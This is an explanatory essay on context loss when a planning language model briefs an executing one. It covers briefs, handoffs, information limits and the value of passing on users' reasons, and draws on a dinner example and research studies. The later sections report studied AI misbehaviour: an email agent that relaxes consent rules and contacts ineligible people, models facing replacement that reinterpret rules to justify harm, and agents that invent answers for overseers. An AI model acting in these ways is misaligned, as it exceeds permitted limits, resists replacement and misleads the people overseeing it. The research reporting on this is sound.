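# Context loss when a planning language model briefs an executing one

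## The planner, the executor and the brief between them

Many AI systems divide a job among several language models. One model, the planner, talks with the user, breaks the task into parts and writes instructions for the others. An executor carries out one part and reports back. Developers also call the planner an orchestrator or lead agent, and the executor a subagent or worker. The planner's instructions to an executor are the brief, and passing a task from one model to another is a handoff. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer this arrangement in their developer tools. The executor usually receives only the brief, not the user's conversation with the planner, so it lacks any information the planner leaves out unless it can find it elsewhere.

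A language model writes from what it learned in training and from its context, the text it receives as input. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source framework for personal AI agents, includes in the context the conversation so far, tool results, material retrieved from long-term memory and the standing instructions that define the agent's role. An agent is a model that reasons, calls a tool such as a web search, receives the result and reasons again, and each round of this loop adds text to the context. Developers measure the context window, the most text a model can take in at once, in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Reasoning gets worse well before the window is full, and *SemaClaw* cites evidence that models make poor use of information in the middle of a long context.

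When the context window fills, the software either cuts off the oldest text or replaces it with a summary. Zhu and colleagues warn that a summary can drop a constraint the user stated early on, and that nothing signals the loss. So a planner at the end of a long conversation may already be writing the brief from an incomplete record of the conversation and work behind it.

To start an executor, the planner calls a tool and writes the brief in the tool's text field. The software around the models then opens a separate context, adds the executor's standing instructions and the brief, and runs a model on the result. The executor reasons and calls tools in a loop, and only its last message goes back to the planner. The planner and executor may well be the same model, but a second copy with a fresh context has none of what the planner has learned about the user.

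OpenAI's *Handoffs*, a documentation page for its Agents SDK (a software kit for building such systems), uses "handoff" in a narrower sense. In a handoff of this kind, a second model takes over the conversation itself and by default receives all of it.

### Why builders split the work

Developers split planning from execution mostly to keep contexts short. If a planner reads every log file and search result itself, the user's instructions soon make up only a small fraction of its context. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide for users of the coding agent Codex, calls the problem context pollution when noise buries useful information, and context rot when performance falls as less relevant detail builds up. OpenAI advises keeping the main agent on requirements, decisions and final outputs, and having executors read the logs and return summaries.

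Executors can also work at the same time, which is faster when the parts of a task do not depend on each other, and they can specialise. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the current documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes executors with their own instructions, a restricted set of tools and, where the task allows, a cheaper model. A code reviewer, for instance, can have tools for reading files but none for changing them.

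Another reason to separate the planner from the executor is to give people a plan they can inspect. In SemaClaw, a model first writes a task graph, which lists the subtasks and marks which must finish before others can start. An ordinary program then runs the graph. Zhu and colleagues contrast this with systems whose nominal orchestrator does most of the reasoning internally and never produces a breakdown that anyone could verify. With an explicit graph, a person can see how the work was meant to proceed and where a run failed.

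The benefits of delegation are less clear than the list of motives suggests. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on the 166 workplace tasks in *MS-Eval*, a benchmark for delegation, and compared delegation with a single agent doing everything. Delegation generally cost more. Most of the open-source models did better and needed fewer steps when they delegated, while the two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, did worse. Ding and colleagues attribute the gains partly to offloaded context and real parallelism, and the waste to unnecessary or redundant delegation. Their delegation scores compare the subtasks a model handed out with an ideal plan, and each run began from one written task description with no person in the loop, so the benchmark is poor evidence on whether a brief can convey what a user said over a long conversation.

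Isolating the planner from the executors keeps test logs out of the planner's context, but it also keeps the user's words out of the executors' contexts. This is a problem for another hope about the design, beyond speed, cost and reliability, which is that the user should have to explain herself only once, in ordinary language. The planner, with its context kept clear of everything else, could turn her wishes into precise instructions, and the executors would need nothing more. OpenAI's advice to keep requirements and decisions in the main conversation fits this hope.

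### A dinner for 40

In an invented example of this loss, a user instructs a planner to arrange a dinner for 40 people on 12 March for at most 2,000 euros. During the conversation, she also mentions three other things.

Background is a fact about the user's situation that bears on the task but isn't an instruction, such as two of the guests needing step-free access. A preference is what the user would rather have when several results would meet the instructions. In this case, she likes quiet, independent restaurants. The reason is the purpose her instructions serve, which is to get two newly merged teams talking to each other over dinner. It shows what to do when an instruction turns out not to fit.

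The planner gives the search for a venue to an executor, with a brief that might plausibly read:

> Find a venue for a dinner for 40 people on 12 March. The total cost must not exceed 2,000 euros. Report the venue's name, address and total price.

Every statement in the brief is true, and someone skimming it would probably approve it. The executor might then come back with the cellar of a busy chain restaurant, at 45 euros a head, 1,800 in total, with the party split between two rooms of 20. That would meet every instruction, but two guests cannot get down the stairs, the user would not have chosen the place, and the separate rooms would make it easy for each team to keep to itself.

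A careful executor might have checked for access anyway, since a party of 40 often includes someone who needs it. It might even have guessed that a host would prefer somewhere quiet, but it could not have guessed the merger. General knowledge can sometimes make up for missing background or a missing preference, but only if the user's case is typical, and the details people mention are often unusual.

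Each omission also causes a different problem. Without the background, the executor can return something these guests can't use. If the preference is missing, the result is usable, but the user likes it less than another option at the same price. Leaving out the reason matters most if the search runs into trouble. If no restaurant can seat 40 in one room for 2,000 euros, an executor that knows about the teams could propose a standing buffet in a single room, while one that doesn't might reasonably consider two rooms just as good.

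### Briefs in Anthropic's research system

Poor briefs appeared early in real products. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a feature that answers research questions by searching the web and the user's connected services. A lead agent analyses the question and plans a strategy. It saves the plan to a memory outside its context, because the software truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens. It then starts several executors, typically three to five at once, which search independently and return their findings. The lead agent combines these, decides whether it needs another round, and finally passes everything to a separate agent that adds the citations.

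At first Anthropic let the lead agent write short instructions, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". Executors misread them or ran the same searches. In one case, an executor explored the 2021 car chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then taught the lead agent to delegate in more detail. It concluded that each executor needs an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear task boundaries.

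The list does not include the user's reasons, background or preferences. A planner could put a reason into the objective ("find out whether the shortage will delay our factory order"), but none of the four items requires this. The list suits the problem Anthropic was fixing, which was mainly that executors got in each other's way. Boundaries would have stopped two executors from both covering 2025, but would not have shown whether this user had any interest in 2021.

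With Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as executors, the system outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research evaluation. In Anthropic's example, the group of agents named every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 by dividing up the companies, while the single agent, searching one step at a time, failed. The right answer to that question is the same whoever asks it. Anthropic attributes the success of such systems mainly to the amount of text they process. The number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The 90.2% improvement is therefore good evidence that several agents find more than one agent does, but much weaker evidence that their briefs conveyed what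 a particular person wanted.

Anthropic said the design was a poor fit for tasks in which all the agents need the same context or the parts depend heavily on each other, and at the time it included most coding among them. Arranging the dinner has some of both problems, since the venue limits the menu and the seating, and the reason for the evening affects all three.

### What an executor receives today

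Claude Code's defaults are the best documented. According to Anthropic, an ordinary executor starts with a fresh context and receives its own standing instructions, the planner's message delegating the task, and a snapshot of the code repository's state. Most executors also receive the project's instruction files, though two built-in ones that explore code and gather material for plans skip these to save time and money. None of them receives the conversation history, the files the planner has already read, or the planner's "auto memory", the notes that Claude keeps from earlier sessions. Soldani (2026), who checked the product's documentation on 12 November 2026, gives the same account in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*.

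Whether a preference reaches the executor therefore depends on where it was stated or stored. If the user had written her taste in restaurants into her personal instruction file, an ordinary executor would have it. If she mentioned it in conversation, or Claude noted it in memory months ago, the executor has it only if the planner repeats it. Anthropic's guide to its Agent SDK calls the delegating prompt the only channel from parent to subagent, and advises developers to include file paths, error messages and decisions in it. Some executors do start with more context. Claude Code can also launch a "fork", which inherits the whole conversation, and Codex users who examined its source code report in the forum thread *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context* that Codex executors inherit it too unless the planner asks for less.

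OpenAI's Agents API, a service for developers who build their own agents, works similarly. According to OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, each executor has its own context and inherits the planner's connected tools and web search settings. Where the developer has set up a working environment, the planner and executors share its files. The planner could therefore supplement a thin brief by saving its notes on the dinner in a shared folder for the executor to read. The executor would still need some sign that the notes exist and matter.

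OpenAI advises giving each task "a clear question and expected result". Soldani asks for more: the exact question, the permitted files or sources, the permitted tools and actions, the return format, the success criteria, and the point at which to stop and report uncertainty. Again the user's reason is missing, which is a little surprising because Soldani's general template for instructing an agent includes context alongside outcome, boundaries and evidence. The closest item to context in the delegation list is the set of files the executor may use.

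Anthropic argues that most rules can be left out of the brief because the planner still has the project's full instructions when it reads the executor's results. The user can ask for the few rules the executor does need to be included in its prompt. In the dinner example, the planner has the note about step-free access, so it could reject the cellar, but only if the executor's report mentioned the stairs. The planner had asked for a name, an address and a price, and the executor didn't know the entrance mattered, so it had little reason to describe it.

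An executor may also brief other executors. By default, Claude Code allows this down to three layers below the main conversation, and each executor writes its briefs from whatever context it has. That context normally includes an earlier brief, whereas the planner had the user's own messages. If the venue executor hands the phone calls to another model, that model cannot ask a restaurant about its entrance for two guests nobody has mentioned to it. The user had hoped to explain her dinner once, and it remains an open question whether splitting the planner from the executor reduces the work of stating what she wants or requires someone to state it again at each boundary.

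## Deciding what the executor has to be told

A planner that has talked with a user for an hour will not copy the whole conversation into a brief, and most tasks don't require it to. But an isolated executor never sees what the planner leaves out and can't reliably reconstruct it, however capable it is. This limit has an exact form in information theory.

### The limit on what gets through

Let U stand for what the user wants, including the background, preferences and reasons behind her instructions. U shapes the record C. The planner writes the brief B from C, and the executor takes some action A on the basis of B alone. The mutual information between two quantities, written I(U;A) for intent and action, measures how much observing one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. It is an average over all the users and requests a system might meet. If the executor would act the same way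 whatever the user wanted, I(U;A) is zero, and it rises as the executor's actions follow users' differing wishes more closely. For a chain of this kind,

I(U;A) ≤ I(U;B) ≤ I(U;C)

The data-processing inequality applies here because each step works only from the previous step's output, so no later step can add information about the original input.

Suppose half of all hosts have a guest who needs step-free access. Whether a particular host does is an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, so the answer contains one bit of information. If the planner writes the same brief in both cases, the brief carries none of that information, and the executor cannot pick accessible venues more often for the hosts who need them than for those who don't. A stronger executor, or the same one with more time to think, would face the same limit.

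The record may be poor to begin with. If the software has already summarised the conversation, C has shrunk before the planner starts writing. Some conversations also never establish what the user means. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) lists habits that earlier research found harmful to mutual understanding, including answering in a single turn and leaving the person to do most of the work of making sure both sides mean the same thing.

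The inequality limits how closely actions can track intentions, not how often they turn out well. An executor that requires a step-free entrance for every dinner has learned nothing about any particular host, but steps at the entrance will never keep a guest out. Good guesses about people improve outcomes in this way without removing the limit.

The inequality assumes that the brief is the only route from the user to the executor, so it no longer applies as stated when there are shared files or memory. An executor that reads the user's personal instruction file, or opens notes the planner saved in a shared folder, has a second route, and the limit then applies to the brief and those files together. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) proves more generally that, in multi-step reasoning, a later stage with its own access to the evidence has at least as much information as the earlier messages alone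 would give it, and more whenever the evidence contains something those messages lacked.

### What delegated pipelines lose

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, apply the limit to decisions. They model a multi-agent system as a network of decision makers that share some information, such as the user's request, and send each other messages. Unless new information enters the network, for example from a tool or a database, it cannot outperform a single decision maker who sees the same material and uses it perfectly.

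They also derive the size of the loss when a system is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. This loss equals the information about that answer that is in the original material but missing from the final message. Over a chain of handoffs, the total loss is the sum of the losses at each handoff.

Ao and colleagues gave gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects. With a single stage, the model answered 90.7% correctly. Accuracy was 41.2% with two stages, 43.5% with three, and 22.5% with five. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

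In Ao's experiment, the later stages never saw the question and the first stage was told not to answer it, so the later stages had to work from notes on an unsolved problem. Most planners would simply copy an exam question into the brief. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) attributes the collapse to stages that transform what they receive, because a strong model told to relay a message faithfully lost almost nothing over six handoffs. The figures of 90.7% and 22.5% are therefore a poor estimate of how much an ordinary handoff loses. But a planner that reduces an hour of conversation to four lines is also transforming it, and in that respect it is more like Ao's first stage than Zeng's relay.

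A smaller experiment by Ao and colleagues separates the effect of missing information from that of poor reasoning. Language agents had to assign providers to appointments, working from very short reports on the records. A planner got five of eight cases right. A reviewer that saw the same reports also got five right, while one that could open the records got all eight, after reading an average of 2.25 more records. Eight cases is a small sample, but Ao and colleagues also calculated the best possible decision for each set of reports, and the planner and the report-only reviewer had both reached it, so more reasoning about the reports could not have improved their odds.

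These results don't make delegation a mistake, because the proofs assume a perfect decision maker, which no real model is. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use the same inequality to argue for a single agent over several, given equal amounts of thinking. They allow that a team may do better once the single agent's ability to use its context has deteriorated enough, although the team still cannot have more information than the full context contains. *PACE* (2026), a paper on when teams of agents are worth using, adds that the constraint can fail to apply to tasks with divided contexts or outside tools.

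Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, describe this as a trade-off. A single agent makes more mistakes per step as its context fills up. A series of agents with fresh contexts avoids those mistakes but loses information each time one agent summarises its work for the next. Splitting the work helps once the mistakes avoided outweigh the handoff losses. Anchan and Sen measured both effects for one model reconciling a ledger, and calculated that splitting should start to do better at about 10 transactions. It did do better at 20, 50 and 100, but they compared no other lengths, so the crossing point is untested. A ledger is also easier to hand over than a user's wishes for a dinner, because a running balance and a few open items sum up most of what came before.

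### When a short brief is enough

A brief is good enough if, in every situation the executor may meet, the best action given the brief is also the best action given the record. "Best" means best for the user, taking into account whatever the executor has found out by then. A good brief therefore doesn't have to keep as much information as it can, although the inequality might suggest that it does.

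The user may have told the planner who the two guests are, how long they have worked for her and why they cannot manage stairs. An executor searching for a restaurant would make the same choice if told only that two guests need step-free access. Another executor arranging the seating might also need their names, so a brief that is enough for one part of a job may not be enough for another.

The hard part of the definition is "every situation the executor may meet". The planner's original brief, which gave the date, headcount and budget, would have been sufficient as far as access goes in a town where all the rooms for 40 are at street level, but not in a city full of cellar restaurants. A person checking the brief before it goes out could not tell whether it was sufficient just by reading it, because that depends on the restaurants.

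### The price of leaving a fact out

Few briefs will fully meet this standard, so the planner needs a way to rank facts. For each fact, it can estimate the chance p that knowing it would change the executor's choice, and multiply p by L, the harm a wrong choice would do. The fact belongs in the brief if p × L is greater than the downside of including it.

In the example of the two guests, suppose that 30% of the otherwise suitable venues lack step-free access and that moving the booking once somebody notices costs 400 euros. An executor that hasn't been told about the guests will choose one of these venues about 30% of the time, so leaving the fact out costs 0.3 × 400 = 120 euros on average. If the executor would have checked the entrance unprompted half the time, the average drops to 60 euros. If nobody notices until the guests arrive, the cost is far more than 400 euros.

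The cost of leaving out a preference is harder to estimate, because ignoring it doesn't lead to a bill. One way to estimate it is to ask how much the user would pay to have the preference met. If 60% of the candidates are noisy or belong to chains, and she would pay 50 euros to avoid them, then leaving out her preference costs 30 euros on average.

Including a fact does a little harm, mainly by drawing the executor's attention away from everything else, and less through the price of the extra words. Anchan and Sen illustrate this with a curve on which each additional token lowers the chance of getting a step right by about 0.0005%, a number they chose as plausible but did not measure. On that curve, a 30-token fact carried through a search of 20 steps raises the chance of failure by at most 0.3 percentage points. If a failed search also costs 400 euros, mentioning the guests costs about 1.20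 euros, roughly a hundredth of what leaving them out would cost.

Now suppose the user mentioned that a colleague has just moved to the north of the city. Perhaps one time in 200, this would change which of two venues is better, and the wrong choice would mean a 30-euro taxi ride. Omitting the fact costs 15 cents on average, so the planner should leave it out. Including or omitting one such fact would do little harm, but including a hundred would, by the same reckoning, save 15 euros in total and cut the executor's chance of success by about a quarter.

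A planner is unlikely to have reliable numbers for all this, and every figure in the dinner example is invented. Very rough estimates can still be useful because the facts differ so much in importance. The guests' access scores 800 times higher than the colleague's move, so large errors in any of the inputs would not change the ranking.

The calculation should be adjusted for facts the executor could look up itself. If the planner leaves out a restaurant's opening hours, the executor can find them with one visit to the restaurant's website, provided it checks there, but it can't find the guests' needs on any website. Ao and colleagues prove a result that shows how much this can matter. An inspector learns whether each of ten resources is available and where a single backup is hidden among 1,024 places, but can pass on only ten bits. Each of the ten resources is requested more often than the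 backup. Reporting the ten availabilities gives the best chance of an immediate right answer, but finding the backup for certain can then take 1,023 checks. Reporting the backup's location makes immediate answers less accurate, but any request can then be settled with a single check. A planner that keeps only the facts most likely to come up may drop a rarer one that the executor has no practical way to recover.

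Another weakness is that the method evaluates each fact separately, while some facts are useful only in combination. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran maths problems through pipelines in which each stage was a separate call to the same model. In one condition, every stage after the first saw only the previous stage's message. In the other, it also saw the original problem. The largest difference was 40.5 percentage points, for Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, which solved 15.0% of the problems when later stages saw only the message and 55.5% when they also saw the original problem.

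In a shorter pipeline, Bu and colleagues had one stage list "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked". The same model then scored 36.5 points lower without the original problem. When they told that stage to keep "every relationship stated between them" as well, the loss fell to 7.0 points, and the extra instruction reduced the loss for all nine models they tried it on. Showing the stages half of the original problem recovered almost none of the loss. The models were small, with at most 24 billion parameters, but the problem also affected newer ones such as gemma-4-12B, which lost 37.0 points in the longer pipeline.

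Maths problems are an extreme case, since one missing relation usually makes them unsolvable. But it is easy to make the same kind of error when briefing an executor to plan a dinner. A planner could pass on the 40 guests, the date of 12 March and the budget of 2,000 euros, but leave out that the budget has to cover the wine. All the figures would be right, yet the executor could follow them and still spend the whole budget on food.

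### Choosing before the search has begun

The estimates also depend on information the planner doesn't have yet. To find out what share of venues lack step-free access, it would have to search venues, which is the task it is about to delegate. Doing the search first would show which facts matter, but it would also make the executor unnecessary.

General knowledge helps the planner predict some of what the executor will need to know. For example, old city centres have many cellars, and parties of 40 are hard to seat. General knowledge helps least with unexpected events. Suppose a trade fair has taken every large room in the city on 12 March, and only restaurants with two smaller rooms are left. The user wanted the dinner so that two merged teams could get to know each other. The planner might have thought this reason was very unlikely to affect the choice of venue, but it is now the most important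 thing the executor could have known.

People who work together face a version of this problem and mostly solve it by talking. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) calls what two people mutually know, believe and assume their common ground. To add to it, the speaker has to say something and the listener has to give some evidence of having understood, such as a nod, a relevant answer or unbroken attention. The two continue until both believe that the listener has understood well enough "for current purposes". In one recorded example, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?" and answers the question only after he says yes.

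Clark and Brennan argue that people try to minimise the total work that speaker and listener do between them. Saying something rough and letting the listener help repair it often takes less effort than composing a perfect sentence alone. The planner in the dinner example cannot save effort this way. If the executor cannot reply before it finishes, any misunderstanding will first show up in the finished result.

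A brief is closer to a letter than to a conversation. Letters and email have only two of the eight properties of a medium that Clark and Brennan consider: the reader can reread the message, and the writer can revise it before sending. They note that email is harder to understand than talk because the reader has to imagine a suitable context for the message and its sender. An executor does the same with a brief, and it will imagine a typical host.

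A developer can look up exactly what enters an executor's context and could give the planner that list. The planner would then not have to guess what the executor has been told, as a letter writer must guess what a distant reader knows. It would still have to account for the list while writing, with its own context full of information the executor lacks.

People are bad at this even when much depends on it. In *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010) interviewed junior doctors at a children's hospital during shift changes. They asked those going off duty to predict what information their replacements would report as important. Arora says in *Problems with handoffs* (Today's Hospitalist) that the most important piece failed to get across 60% of the time, although both sides rated the communication very highly. Boaz Keysar,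 a psychologist who co-wrote the study, comments in *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (UChicago Medicine) that people find it very difficult to gauge how well others understand them.

Selecting the right information seems to improve a briefing more than adding information does. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* compared doctors' handoffs with a standard checklist. Experts judged more than 60% of what the doctors passed on to be unnecessary, yet almost half of the essential information was missing. The doctors who included more of the essentials also tended to include less that was irrelevant. Experts disagree considerably about what counts as essential, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

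These are studies of people, some of them at the end of a night on call, so they don't establish how often a language model makes the same mistake. A planner doesn't get tired, and it can reread the whole record as it writes. But it has the same opportunity to make the mistake, because the brief makes sense without the missing fact to a writer who already has that fact in view.

One finding about the junior doctors applies more directly. In the same Chicago study, to-do items and if-then advice got across better than background knowledge passed on in bulk. For the dinner, the planner would write "if the entrance has steps, rule the venue out" instead of a paragraph about the guests. Such advice is short, and the executor doesn't have to work out why a fact is there. But the planner can only write an "if" for a situation it has foreseen, and it probably wouldn't have written one for the trade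 fair. With only two-room restaurants left, the executor would have no basis for choosing unless the planner had also explained why the user was holding the dinner.

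## Passing on the user's reasons

Economists and lawyers have long studied the same gap in contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare designing an AI system's goals with hiring a person. Ideally, the two sides would sign a complete contingent contract, which fixes the worker's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Nobody can write such a contract, because the parties can't foresee everything, drafting terms for what they do foresee takes effort, and some circumstances are hard to describe exactly or to verify afterwards. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, since the parties probably don't intend delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

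Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote about reward functions, the numerical scores that guide an AI system's learning, but a brief has the same problem. Ten yes-or-no facts about a venue allow 1,024 combinations, and each further fact doubles the number. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models and adds that human values would be hard to turn into exact scores even if designers could list every case.

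People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom supply many of the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. If a vase is in her path, she walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would ignore the vase. A language model is probably closer to the worker, since its training text is full of human customs. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield then change the case so that the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, and nobody cares about the vase. The worker now has to know what the boxes are for. The person who wants a job done has to supply the reason for it, because custom only fills gaps that are much the same for everyone.

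### Two rooms of 20

Suppose the planner adds the need for step-free access and the user's taste for quiet, independent restaurants to its brief for the dinner. The executor finds two candidates. One is a family-run restaurant with two quiet ground-floor rooms that seat 20 each, at 46 euros a head, or 1,840 in total. The other is also independent and quiet and seats all 40 guests in one room, but has a plainer menu and costs 49 euros a head, or 1,960 in total.

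Both restaurants meet every instruction, and the executor would sensibly recommend the one with two rooms, because its food is better and its price is lower. But the two merged teams would probably take a room each and spend the evening apart, which would defeat the point of the dinner.

An executor given this reason would choose the single room. If the trade fair had left no large room free, it could ask the restaurant whether the doors between the two rooms open, suggest a seating plan that mixes the teams, or have half the guests change rooms before dessert. It could also warn the planner that the booking might not do what the user wants. Without the reason, it would report the two rooms as a success. Soldani's checklist for briefs includes the point at which an executor should stop and report uncertainty, but that would not help here because the executor would have no grounds for uncertainty.

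The planner could instead have written "all guests in one room". If such a room was available, that rule would probably prevent the mistake more reliably than the reason, because it leaves less to the executor's judgement. But the planner would have had to anticipate the use of separate rooms, and the rule fits the purpose imperfectly. It excludes two rooms with the doors open between them, and it allows a single hall with one long table for each team.

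Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that an agent given an order without a reason can't distinguish a sensible exception from one that defeats the point of the order. The agent doesn't know when the person who gave the order would have decided otherwise. Lumbroso describes building a mobile app with several AI models. When the text on one screen was too small, he told them that people had to take in that screen in about a second. Telling them to enlarge the text would have fixed that fault, but the reason could also guide later layout choices. Lumbroso offers episodes from this project as illustrations and says that a skilled user might have had good results from a capable model anyway.

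The executor still needs the user's budget and preferences along with her reason. If it knows only that the teams should talk, it can't tell how much extra she would pay for a single room, or whether she would accept a noisier place where people mingle more.

Planners that rank facts by the expected harm of leaving them out are likely to undervalue the user's reasons, because each surprise that would make a given reason useful is unlikely on its own. But if there are twenty such surprises, each independent and with a 1% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 18%.

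### Experiments on stated purpose

Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, tested an AI agent at a fictional Hong Kong asset manager. The agent ran on the model deepseek-chat, could search 415 made-up contact records and send emails, and had to send clients a quarterly performance update. In one version, its standing instructions limited the recipients to existing clients who counted as professional investors and had consented to direct marketing. 14 people met all three conditions. In the other version, the instructions described its job only as helping "with client communications and quarterly reporting".

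A simulated manager then sent up to six messages complaining that the agent had reached too few people. None of the messages gave permission to drop a condition. If the agent asked whom to include, it got an evasive answer, such as being invited to use its judgement.

The agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when its instructions included the conditions, and in 13 of 15 when they didn't. In the worst run without the conditions, it reached 220 people. (The paper's abstract gives 2 of 15 for the first figure, but that comes from runs in which the manager sent only three messages.) Every run in both versions included at least one search beyond the permitted audience. The conditions therefore did little to stop the agent from looking for more people, but they usually stopped it from emailing them.

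Voroshilov describes this as the effect of stating the agent's purpose. But the vague version lacked three conditions on who could receive an email, and neither version explained why consent mattered or what the firm hoped to achieve with the update. The experiment provides good evidence that a planner shouldn't leave out constraints, but little evidence about whether it should pass on reasons. Voroshilov wrote both sets of instructions, so the experiment had no planner. The only other model tested was GPT-4o, in two unfinished runs. Voroshilov, who has a commercial interest in AI governance advice, did all the scoring alone.

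In one version of the records Voroshilov used, only 8 people were eligible. Dropping the requirement that they be professional investors would have raised this to 19, and dropping the requirement for consent would have raised it to 140. The agent relaxed the consent requirement in all 15 runs. Marketing to people without their consent is an offence in Hong Kong that carries up to three years in prison. An agent given this reason for the rule might have been less willing to relax it, but Voroshilov didn't test this.

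Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, come closer to isolating the effect of reasons, although they put the reasons into a model's training, not into a brief. They wrote three versions of a document with the same five rules. The first had only the rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third instead added detailed subrules to match the second's length. They trained Qwen models, which are open models from Alibaba, on material about each version and then on examples of good behaviour. They then tested the models in the role of a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm.

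Some models trained on the bare rules reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions. In a Qwen2.5 model, the rate of this misuse was 20% with the bare rules, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the explanations. In a Qwen3 model, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. The documents with subrules and with explanations were the same length, so length alone can't explain why the explanations worked better.

Li and colleagues also trained two copies of a small Llama model on identical examples of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had first read documents that attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other had read documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American political positions. Reasons in a brief are likewise supposed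 to guide choices that the instructions don't cover. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic similarly reports that training on examples of good behaviour was often insufficient, and that teaching Claude to explain why some actions are better than others was among its most effective methods. But training changes the model itself through a large body of text, whereas an executor reads a few sentences once.

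Evidence from studies of people also supports giving reasons. Lumbroso cites a 2017 meta-analysis by Steingut, Patall and Trimble, which combined 23 experiments and found that attaching a rationale to a request slightly to moderately improved engagement and performance. Rationales worked best when they supported people's autonomy and did not try to control them. Rationales also slightly lowered people's sense of their own competence. Some of the benefit presumably came from motivation, which is a weak basis for predicting what a language model will do.

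Armies formally pass on reasons through a commander's intent, a short statement of what an operation is meant to achieve, so that subordinates can still act sensibly when the plan no longer fits. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, studied how well this works. Four US Army battalion commanders wrote orders that included their intent, and four company commanders under each of them planned from those orders. The company commanders then faced two unexpected situations. In one, they could not complete their mission as planned but could still serve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, they finished easily and had to decide what to do next.

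The battalion commanders judged that their subordinates' decisions matched their intent in 17 of 32 cases. Three of these matches were coincidences, and in three others the decision differed substantially from what the commander had wanted, which leaves 11 good matches, or 34%. Company commanders who had served longer under the same superior did no better. The company commanders whose decisions matched had referred back to the statement of intent, while the others generally hadn't. No group worked without such a statement, so the study can't show how much the statement helped. It does show that trained officers with a shared doctrine often fail to act on a purpose they have in writing.

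A capable executor might guess the user's reason from her instructions, but the improved brief for the dinner contains no trace of the merger. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) tested a related skill in five Llama and Gemma models, using requests that did contain the user's intent. The study reworded the requests by translating them through several languages and back into English, then measured how much the answers depended on what the user wanted and how much on the wording. Larger models usually followed the user's intent more closely, but the gains were uneven and often modest.

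No published experiment appears to take briefs written by a planner, remove only the user's reasons and compare what the executors do. The case for passing on reasons is therefore indirect.

### False reasons and firm instructions

A wrong reason could do more harm than a missing one. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested something similar with software bugs. They chose bug reports that at least three of five models had already solved, and had another model, o4-mini, add a plausible but false explanation of the cause. They ran an agent on each report until it was ready to act, then asked various models for the next step. By o4-mini's scoring, the false explanation misled GPT-4o in 35% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 20%.

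The idea for the test came from a real bug report about a function that averages accuracy scores over the labels a user selects. The function ignored the selection and averaged over all the labels. The person who reported the bug thought it occurred only when the selection included label 0, so the agent wrote a special case for label 0 and left the real fault in place.

These models are now old, and o4-mini's scores agreed with human judgements only about three-quarters of the time on a sample from the whole benchmark. The explanations were also about the causes of bugs, not anyone's purpose. A false purpose may be more dangerous than a false diagnosis, because an agent can check a diagnosis against the code, but an executor searching for restaurants has no independent way to find out why the user is holding a dinner.

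Training may make models harder to mislead. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted a plausible but wrong rationale into the model's own reasoning. The test used 400 pairs of possible actions from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The original model chose the action the rationale favoured 81.75% of the time, and after the training the paper proposes, it did so 28.25% of the time. A model may treat a planner's reason differently from one in its own reasoning, so neither rate applies directly to briefs.

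The planner might also invent the reason. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that asked a simulated chief technology officer to approve taking some code repositories offline. When she asked how long they would be unavailable, the agent answered one to two weeks, although nothing in its context supported this. In further tests built around questions that an agent couldn't answer, GPT-4o made up an answer or failed to deal with the question 32% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 37% of the time.

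A planner that has to give a reason in every brief may invent one when the user hasn't given any. If she has said only that she needs a venue for 40, the planner could easily guess "team bonding". But the event might be a farewell dinner for two directors, where everyone should be able to see and hear the speeches, and an executor that arranged for people to move between rooms would make that harder. Planners also add false facts to briefs, but a false reason can affect every choice the executor makes. Lumbroso expects that an agent trained to win approval will fill a rationale field with something that only looks like a rationale.

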